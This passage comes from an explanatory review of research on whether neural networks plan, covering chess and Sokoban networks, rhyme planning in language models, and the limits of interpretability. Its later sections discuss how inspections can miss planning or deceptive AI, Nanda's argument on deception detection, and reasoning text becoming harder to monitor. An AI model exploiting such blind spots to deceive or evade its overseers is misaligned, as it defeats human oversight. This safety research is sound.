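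This is good evidence that caution plays a part, though the figure probably overstates how much of the problem is an override. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change also solved about a third of those that the network had not solved at any layer, where there was no correct answer to restore. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so making the network more aggressive helps for that reason too. With the change, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously got wrong, but failed 129 it had previously solved. The researchers have not worked out how the network implements its caution.

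The last layer overrides the winning move in most forgotten puzzles, but it also helps make the network strong in ordinary games. In most of these puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, so the final part of that layer displaced it. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the complete network had a rating of 2,268, and the version without the last layer had a rating of 1,670.

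A bad training target doesn't explain the failures either. On the forgotten puzzles, the tree search that Leela's network learns to imitate gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The puzzles probably never came up in training, and the network seems to have applied a heuristic that works well in typical games.

Finding an algorithm inside a network therefore doesn't show that the algorithm determines what the network does. A delivery robot could have a component that finds the four-minute route and still drive to the barrier, because a stronger habit controls the wheels. An inspector would be wrong to predict the robot's behaviour from its route planner, or to conclude from its stopping at the barrier that it had no route planner.

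### The four questions applied to both networks

The four questions about a claimed planner give different results for the two networks.

| Question | Sokoban network | Leela's policy network |
|---|---|---|
| Does it represent the future? | yes, about 50 steps ahead | yes in selected puzzles, faintly up to the seventh move |
| Does that representation cause its actions? | yes | it influences them, but other parts can override it |
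| Does it generate and compare alternatives? | yes, in a simple form | not shown |
| Can its objective be changed separately? | not shown | not shown |

For chess, the third question is the most disputed. Jenner and colleagues tested only whether Leela follows one line of play and left the comparison of several lines to later work. Cruz tested this on 609 puzzles that have two roughly equal winning lines, where Leela gave the first move of each a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, which Cruz takes as evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves.

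The experiment shows look-ahead along both lines, but it is weaker evidence that Leela compares them. The network's move probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that weakens one of two leading moves strengthens the other. The result would be the same if Leela gathered support for each move separately and compared only the totals at the output. Cruz's analysis is consistent with this, since in some of these puzzles the main attention head carried information back along each line independently.

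The evidence would be stronger if the network followed a line of play, found it to be worse, and dropped it for that reason. In the forgotten puzzles, the network does drop moves it had favoured, but apparently not because it predicted a worse result. The network can also estimate the chance of winning from a given position. When Sandmann and his co-authors gave it the positions after the correct move and after the move it had chosen, its estimate favoured the correct move in 97% of the puzzles.

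On the fourth question, the edits to both networks changed how they played rather than their goals. Leela played less cautiously but still played to win. The edited Sokoban network took longer routes but still pushed boxes onto targets. Because that network extends paths backwards from whatever it registers as a target, an engineer could try marking an empty square as a target in the channels that record objects. If the network then pushed a box there, the edit would have given it a new destination, though not a new kind of goal.

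## Planning inside language models

In the Sokoban and chess networks, researchers could look for information about a future move at a particular square of the board. A language model has no board, and its nearest equivalent of a future move is a word it will write later. The first three questions about a claimed planner are then whether the model's activations contain information about words it has not written yet, whether this information influences the words leading up to them, and whether the model compares several possible continuations and picks one.

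Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, show how the first claim can hold without the second. When a model reads "The capital of Texas", its activations may already represent Austin, and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the representation doesn't affect the word in between, which is "is" whatever the capital. Hanna and Ameisen use *forward planning* for an early representation that causes the later word, and *backward planning* for one that also shapes the words before it. They call it planning only when a model does both. Even then, the model may look ahead without searching.

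### Information without preparation

At each position, a language model is trained to predict only the next token. However, the activations at one position also feed into later positions, so training can adjust early computations to help later predictions. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why activations might contain information about later words. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next word but will help with later ones. In *breadcrumbs*, whatever helps predict the next word also happens to help with later words. For example, if a text is a cake recipe, "sugar" is more likely as the next word and "oven" is more likely twenty words later. A probe might then predict "oven" from the activations even though the model had computed nothing in preparation for it.

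To separate the two, Wu and his co-authors trained some models "myopically", so that errors at later positions could not adjust the computation at earlier ones. They first used an artificial task that rewards preparation. The model received a series of random numbers and usually had to repeat the latest one, but occasionally had to add up a sine calculated from each of the previous ten. A small model can't easily calculate ten sines at once, so it does better to calculate each one when the number arrives. Ordinary models learned to do this even when the sum came up only 1% of the time, although about nine in ten of the stored sines were never needed. Myopic models did little better than a program that always answers zero.

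Ordinary English gave a different result. The researchers trained GPT-2, a 2019 design with 124 million weights, and measured its prediction error, where lower is better. The error was 3.28 with normal training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that could see only the current token. Myopic training therefore removed only about 6% of the benefit the model got from earlier text, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. In a family of larger models, with up to 2.8 billion weights, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with size.

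Pre-caching is weaker than planning what to write, because a model can store a value, such as a sine, for later use without changing its current output. To show that a later word influences an earlier one, researchers have to intervene on the model's representation of the later word.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. They asked it to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace how Haiku produced this line, they used a second network that imitates parts of Haiku with 30 million *features*, many of which respond to a single recognizable concept. They then tested their explanations by changing the corresponding activations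 in Haiku itself.

The sound of "grab it" activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words before it to fit. The "rabbit" features had also made "like" more probable, since a comparison is a natural way to connect hunger to a rabbit.

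The researchers could also insert a word that didn't rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". When they added features for "green" at the line break, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, a similar change had an effect only when they made it at the line break.

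This is good evidence that a planned word can shape a whole line, at least in some poems. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't always plan. They also say that their method satisfactorily explains about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are the successes.

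The evidence that Haiku compares continuations is much weaker. Lindsey and colleagues describe it as considering several possibilities, and they did find two candidate rhymes active at the same time. But a model nearly always assigns some probability to more than one next word, and one candidate can be stronger from the start without the model comparing the lines each would lead to. The evidence would be more convincing if "rabbit" began as the stronger candidate in a poem and then became the weaker one because no sensible line could end with it.

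### Smaller models and shorter plans

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers counted a feature as planning if it pointed to a later token and if suppressing it changed the next token, changed at least one token on the way to the later one, and made the later one disappear. No feature passed this test. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word. The model seems to have combined the sound of "grab it" with the idea of compulsion in "had to", which the researchers call improvisation.

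The same model did plan in some programming tasks. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which has index 1 in the programming language Python. Eight tokens before the model wrote that "1", when it was about to write a comma, a feature for "1" was already active. After the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote the "1", and produced a program that failed its test. In other tasks the model improvised, and it sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next. In some cases the researchers could not tell which it was doing, for example when the later token already appeared in the prompt.

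Hanna and Ameisen tested an even shorter plan. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to work out the noun before it can choose "an" over "a". In the Qwen-3 family, only models with at least 14 billion weights succeeded consistently on simple tasks like this one. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion, always chose "a". Some smaller models could do a subtraction correctly and still write "there are 1 dog", so failing to work out the later word doesn't explain all the errors.

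In the 14-billion-weight model, features for "accountant" were active before the article and activated other features for "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely. Where models had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features for the planned noun by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, so the smaller models seem to have a weaker version of the same mechanism. Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct, presumably because "a" is the default.

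Couplets were harder for these models. They wrote most of the second line with little sign of planning for the rhyme. Near the end of the line, features that mark an approaching line ending made the models retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for that sound with those for another, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with their normal rhyming success rate of about 60%. But the words they wrote before the rhyme did not make the new rhyme easier to reach than the original words did, so the models showed forward planning with little backward planning. The exceptions were short phrases such as "in the night", where a feature for "night" could become active before the phrase began.

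### Encoded at the line break, but used elsewhere

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether other models have a rhyme ready at the line break, as Haiku may. It covered 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion weights. In the larger models, probes predicted the coming rhyme word much better from activations at the line break than from activations at the words that followed. Ma and Rui then replaced the line-break activations with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B produced the other rhyme 67% of the time, but the other 13 models did so at most 7% of the time, even when the researchers replaced the activations at every layer.

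In most of the other models, the researchers could change the rhyme by replacing the activations at the last word of the first line. These models apparently attend to that word as they write and make little use of the activations at the line break. In Gemma-3-27B, from around layer 30 of 62, the rhyme changes when the activations at the line break are replaced instead. Five attention heads, which copy information from the last word to the line break, account for about 90% of this effect.

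This experiment measured only the final rhyme, so it doesn't show that the rhyme shaped the rest of the line, even for Gemma-3-27B. It also used only five pairs of poems. Changing the rhyme by replacing activations at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of a plan in any model, because replacing the early activations for "fright" with those for "fear" is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt.

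In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) nevertheless conclude that all 23 models they tested plan. The models have between 1 and 32 billion weights. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for "sick", and added the difference to the activations of a new line that rhymes with "sick". In nearly all the models, this *steering* produced a rhyme with "pain" about as often as the model normally rhymed. Steering at the last word always worked, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B, a model that Ma and Rui did not test.

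Maar and colleagues tested whether the rhyme shaped the rest of the line by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the model to fill in the missing word. One model had followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If it chose the earlier words to set up the rhyme, "And stood for years, enduring every" should still lead to a word like "trick" more often than chance. All the models passed this test, and lines written while a model was steered towards a different rhyme led to that rhyme almost as reliably.

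This conflicts less with Hanna and Ameisen's result than it seems to. Hanna and Ameisen were still steering the model towards the new rhyme when they tested whether the earlier words helped, so those words could add less. Maar and colleagues' test is more sensitive, but a line can pass it even if only its last few words lead towards the rhyme. In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that carry the rhyme forward matter mostly near the end of the line. Many of these models may therefore plan a closing phrase rather than a whole line.

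The two studies' results on "a" and "an" could also both be true, although they seem to disagree. Maar and colleagues steered models from one answer to another at the end of a question, and the choice of article shifted in all 23 models. A small model can become more likely to write "an" and still usually write "a".

| Study | Model | Task | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-2, 124 million weights | ordinary text | training without feedback from later words | little preparation for later words |
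| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | couplets | suppressing and inserting features | a planned rhyme can shape the whole line |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | a couplet and short programs | suppressing features for later tokens | improvises the couplet, plans in some programs |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion weights | "a" or "an", couplets | changing features | reliable on articles only at 14 billion; little planning in couplets |
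| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, up to 70 billion weights | couplets | probes and activation patching | only Gemma-3-27B uses the rhyme at the line break |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, up to 32 billion weights | couplets, questions | steering | earlier words shift in every model |

### The next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, looked for planning further ahead, but they count any information about upcoming text as planning if a decoder can extract it. They tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from Llama-3.2-3B's activations at the blank line before it. In one method, they inserted the activations into a copy of the model with an otherwise empty prompt and had it generate text. In the other, they trained a decoder to turn the activations into text.

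They scored each reconstruction by its similarity in meaning to the real paragraph. A model with no information scored 0.20, the pasted activations 0.43 and the trained decoder 0.55. A model that could see the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50, so the activations provide roughly as much information as five tokens. The decoder's text was on a related subject 76% of the time but shared moderately detailed content only 3% of the time. When the researchers tried to reconstruct an outline of the whole answer before the model had begun writing it, they recovered little beyond the general subject.

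In a separate test, Gemma-2-9B wrote two paragraphs on different topics. Text reconstructed from its activations had an average similarity to the second paragraph of 0.12 before the paragraph break and 0.48 at the break. The activations therefore contained little about the second paragraph until the model was about to start it.

The breadcrumbs explanation could account for much of this. A model needs the subject of a paragraph to predict its first word, and the same information helps it predict every word that follows. The pasted activations cause the copy to write about the right subject, but this doesn't show that the model chose its opening words to reach a particular later point.

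### Can small transformers learn to search?

Researchers can list the alternatives a model should consider in a path-finding puzzle, which they can't do for ordinary text. For *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer on trees with 16 points. The model received a tree's connections in random order and had to write out the path from the root to a goal at the tip of a branch. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

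The model works backwards from the goal. Suppose the connections are 1→2, 1→3, 3→4, 3→5 and 5→6, the start is 1, and the goal is 6. The first layer links the two ends of each connection. The second layer finds that 6 comes from 5, the third that 5 comes from 3, and the fourth that 3 comes from 1. The model has reached the start, so it writes 3 as the next step. To test this account, the researchers replaced each layer's attention output with the output from a different tree in which the backward path had reached the same point at that layer. The model performed almost as well on paths of up to five steps, the most that six layers can trace this way.

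For longer paths, the model traces sections of the tree in parallel from several points and stores them at positions in the prompt that it no longer needs. It then joins the sections that overlap. If that fails, it uses a heuristic that favours neighbouring points with further connections over dead ends.

This is planning in the sense of working out steps towards a goal, but it involves little comparison of routes. Each point in a tree has only one parent, so only one path leads up from the goal. The delivery robot had a harder problem because several routes led to the same customer.

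Saparov and colleagues studied general networks of connected points in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024). With a suitable mix of training examples, small transformers learned to work out which points could be reached from each point, processing all the points in parallel. Each layer combined the sets of reachable points found by the previous layer, so the distance covered could grow exponentially with the number of layers. This is closer to search, because the model covers many possible routes and then selects a step from which the goal is reachable. But training became harder as the networks of points grew, and neither adding weights nor letting the models write out their search solved the problem.

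A later theoretical paper, *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), shows that a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees if it writes out its steps. The model first writes the path from the goal to the root and then reverses it. This doesn't answer Saparov and colleagues, because each node in a tree has only one parent, so the model again has only one path it can follow to the root.

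### How far ahead?

The most widely supported claim is that activations contain information about later words, even the general subject of the next paragraph, though much of this information may be a by-product of predicting the next word. Good evidence also shows that information about later words can influence the choice of earlier ones, but over shorter distances. The distance is a whole line of verse in Claude 3.5 Haiku, eight tokens in one of Gemma-2-2B's programs, and often only the next word or a short phrase in other models. None of these studies shows a language model comparing several continuations within its activations, although models can do so in written reasoning.

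Language models may come to plan further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen found that both forward and backward planning improved with model size, and that backward planning developed later. They suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because the training text supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have written "a". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own text has to continue from its mistakes, so it may benefit more from choosing early words to fit later ones.

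## Can interpretability show that a network does not plan?

Researchers have not yet found a language model comparing several continuations within its activations, but that doesn't show that no model does so. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, can find planning much more easily than it can rule it out. One good demonstration is enough to show that a network plans, such as an input on which researchers can trace how it compares two futures and acts on the better one. To show that a network doesn't plan, they have to rule out every mechanism that might do this, on every input the network might receive.

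Suppose an inspector examines 200 networks, of which 100 plan. The inspection catches 80% of the planners and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others. It therefore flags 80 planners and 5 other networks, so a flagged network is a planner 94% of the time. It passes 20 planners and 95 others, so a network with a clean result still has a 17% chance of being a planner. In general,

P(planner | clean result) = (1 − s)p / [(1 − s)p + (1 − f)(1 − p)],

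where p is the probability of planning before the inspection, s the share of planners that the method catches, and f the rate of false alarms.

| Share of planners caught | Chance of planning after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 34% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 99% | 1% |

Reducing false alarms would hardly help, since even with none, a network that passes inspection would have a 16.7% chance of being a planner, down from 17.4%. A second method with the same error rates helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. Only 4 planners would then pass both inspections, along with about 90 other networks, so a network that passes both would have a 4% chance of being a planner. But if both methods assume that networks store plans in some simple form, they may miss the same 20 planners, and the second inspection would then add little.

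Nobody knows how often any method detects planning in large models that do plan. To measure this, researchers would need a set of large networks that they already knew planned. They could train some networks to plan, but a method that detects planning in those might miss it in networks that learned to plan through ordinary training. Even with the small Sokoban network, researchers first tentatively concluded that it did not search, and later changed their minds.

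### How an inspection can miss a planner

A network may store its plans in a form that interpretability tools can't read. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe a major obstacle, *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated concepts, and one concept may be spread over many neurons. Probes can pick up some of this scattered information, but a linear probe finds only what a weighted sum of activations can reveal, so it may miss a plan stored in another way.

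Planning may also occur only on rare inputs. If a network plans on one input in a million, a test with 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of including such a case. The inspector would need about three million inputs for a 95% chance. These figures assume that the test inputs resemble those the network will receive in use. A network that compares plans only when it has control of a bank account may never do so in a test that doesn't involve money.

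Another difficulty is that parts of a network may remain unexplained. In the Sokoban network, 21 of the 96 channels had no clear meaning, and in Leela's chess network, one part can override a solution found by another. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, illustrates the difficulty with an image-recognition network in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. A neuron that detects curves feeds into a later curve detector, and the weights between them seem to explain what the later one does. But guaranteeing that explanation would require proving that no other neuron cancels the first one's signal. A proof that a network only follows a rule would likewise have to cover everything that could interfere with the rule.

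### One network, thousands of explanations

Even if an inspector explained a whole network, other explanations might fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

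The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour when everything else is removed. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to describe each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent descriptions per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The researchers tried two algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. A match was perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network. They found 159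 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from such tiny networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

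Many of these explanations differ only in where they place the same algorithm, which would not matter to someone who wants to know whether a network plans. The problem arises when some explanations involve a comparison and others don't. Suppose a small network drives the delivery robot, and the only street that ever closes is South Street between Second and Third. The network might check whether that block is closed, or it might check whether the southern route is slower than the one up Second Street. The two checks always give the same answer, so intervening on that answer can't distinguish them. The inspector has to find situations in which the answers differ, for instance by closing Third Street instead.

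### A map that fits any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about testing whether a network implements a chosen algorithm. The test requires a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back, so that researchers can change a variable and check whether the network responds as the algorithm would. Most researchers allow only linear maps because they assume that networks store information along particular directions in their activations.

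Sutter and colleagues showed that, without a limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. Their proof relies on five assumptions that they consider reasonable. The network must perform the task and be large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in order, and the possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each layer must also have different activations for different inputs, and some setting of its activations must lead to each possible output.

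The last two assumptions explain most of the result. Since every input leaves a distinct pattern in a layer, an unlimited map can identify the input from the pattern and compute the algorithm's variable. When the researchers change that variable, the map can supply activations that produce the answer the algorithm would give. The map itself is then computing the algorithm, so the match is not evidence of how the network computes its answer.

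The experiments show that this can happen in practice. In one task, a language model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm determines the order of the names, then picks one accordingly. With a flexible enough map, this algorithm perfectly matched untrained language models with random weights. The largest model began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly throughout training. A linear map came close only once the model was fully trained.

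The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Linear maps avoid the problem, but they may miss information that a network stores in a more complicated way, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. A more flexible map detects more planners but also produces more false positives. With no limit on flexibility, the test would find a search algorithm in every network that gives the right answers, so it could never show that one of these networks does not plan.

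This casts less doubt on the positive findings about Sokoban and chess than it may seem to, because those researchers mostly used simple probes and supported the results with controls and interventions.

### Nanda's argument about deception

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has made a similar argument about finding AI systems that deceive people. The case for relying on interpretability is that a deceptive system can tell its developers whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal computation looks much harder. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also hoped for wide coverage, writing that looking inside models might let people systematically block all *jailbreaks* (tricks that get around a model's restrictions) instead of discovering them one at a time.

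In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) replied that interpretability has equally serious problems. Current tools miss things, and researchers have no correct answers to check the results against. Networks also seem to contain a long tail of odd heuristics and half-learned behaviour alongside the parts researchers can interpret. Finding deception would be informative, but researchers would learn little from failing to find it: "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" He suggests that a highly reliable method might mean one with a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he doesn't expect current research on either models' internals or their behaviour to achieve that for superintelligent systems.

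In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a reader mentioned a linear-probe detector of strategic deception that was reportedly 95–99% accurate. Nanda answered that he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations, but thought they might for a well-studied model in a well-studied area. A clean result from a test that accurate would still be useful, as the table above shows, but only if the test stays accurate on the model being inspected.

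Planning may be easier to find than deception. Nanda guesses that important abilities belong to the well-organised part of a network and not to the long tail. This seems fairly plausible for strong planning, because generating options, predicting their results and comparing them requires several parts to work together. If he is right, finding nothing in a thorough inspection would be stronger evidence against a powerful general planner than against a small search used for one kind of problem. But signs of planning are harder to interpret than signs of deception, because useful models may plan constantly for harmless reasons.

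Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth pursuing as one of several safeguards. Probes take little enough compute to run all the time and can trigger a more demanding check, and a method that makes different mistakes from behavioural tests adds information even if it is no more accurate. By December 2025 his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the team now preferred work that researchers can test on measurable tasks related to safety.

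In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious. They see interpretability as a possible route to better prediction and control, but say it is unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the important failures that behavioural tests miss. One risk they list is false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding.

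### What limited depth rules out

One could try to prove that a network's architecture can't support a planner, rather than search the network for one. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can depend on one another. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in "The Parallelism Tradeoff" (2023) that a standard transformer, if it stores its numbers with limited precision, can do no more in one pass than a circuit of fixed depth whose gates can count their inputs. Complexity theorists generally believe, but haven't proved, that such circuits can't solve some fairly easy problems. One is determining whether a route connects two points on a map with one-way streets, whatever the map's size.

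The words "however large" make this a weak guarantee, because a network can fail on huge maps and still plan well on every map it receives. Merrill and Sabharwal also found, in "A Little Depth Goes a Long Way" (2025), that the number of layers needed for this problem grows only with the logarithm of the map's size. If each layer doubles the distance covered, as in the small transformers that Saparov and colleagues trained, ten layers are enough for a route of 1,024 blocks. Limited depth mainly restricts long searches, and still allows a network to evaluate many short plans in parallel.

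Even this limit disappears once a model can write text and read it back. In "The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought" (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that if the number of written steps can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve under the same kind of step limit, including many search problems.

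The limit may still help an inspector, because a model has to use its written text to carry out a search too long for one pass. Nanda similarly argues that a model probably needs its written reasoning for intermediate steps in tasks at the edge of its ability. Reading that text might therefore reveal the plans that matter most, but only if the text accurately reflects what the model is computing. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning text of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. One researcher who commented on Nanda's post thought that the systems most in need of control might well reason in internal states that people can't read, and so preferred safeguards that don't depend on the text.

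### Proofs about small networks

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used knowledge of a network's mechanism to prove something about its behaviour on every input. They trained 151 single-layer transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend more strongly to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copy the number that gets the most attention.

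There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. Knowing the mechanism makes much shorter proofs possible. For example, the researchers proved that if a network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on related inputs with four. However, the shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
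|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 1.1 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 98.5% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 83.2% |
| Also simplify how the network directs its attention | 4 million | 79.7% |

The main obstacle was the part of the network that looked like noise. If nobody knows how small errors in different parts combine, a proof has to assume the worst possible combination. Gross and colleagues found that even when the actual errors are small, this worst-case error can grow so quickly from one part to the next that the proof guarantees nothing useful. Their networks had only one layer, while large language models have dozens.

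A guarantee of 98.5% also leaves about 250,000 possible inputs on which the network might do something else. That is acceptable in a claim about average accuracy but not in a claim that a network never plans. These proofs also concern outputs, while planning concerns how a network arrives at them. Proving that a network does not plan would first require a definition of planning that applies to weights and activations, and the existing definitions are not precise enough for that.

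Other theoretical work doesn't promise such a guarantee soon. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) expects a theory that accurately predicts average behaviour rather than one that strictly limits the worst case. The Alignment Research Center wants to understand networks well enough to predict their behaviour without running them on many examples. But in *Competing with sampling*, it hopes only to do as well as running the network on a sample of inputs for networks in general, although it expects better results on trained networks than it can prove.

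### Leaving the planner out

Developers could instead build a system without a planner. This is easy for a hand-written program like the table robot. It is harder with a trained network, because training may produce a planner anyway, as it arguably did in the Sokoban network. The measures that Hubinger and colleagues suggested against learned optimizers make that outcome less likely but don't rule it out.

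A reader of Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deceptive mechanism it contained. The same idea would apply to planning. For a network that finds the largest of four numbers, researchers could write a short program that does the same thing and plainly contains no planner.

Doing this with a large model is a long way off. Another commenter wrote that no explanation so far accounted for more than about 20–50% of the small parts of a model it was meant to explain. Another worry was that a reconstruction might retain more than its makers realise. If they rewrite a network's activations as a list of readable concepts, each with a number for its strength, the exact numbers could still carry information that the labels don't capture, and the next part of the network could use it. Many components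 that each make sense on their own could also do something unexpected together, so the researchers would have to check the reconstructed system for planning too.
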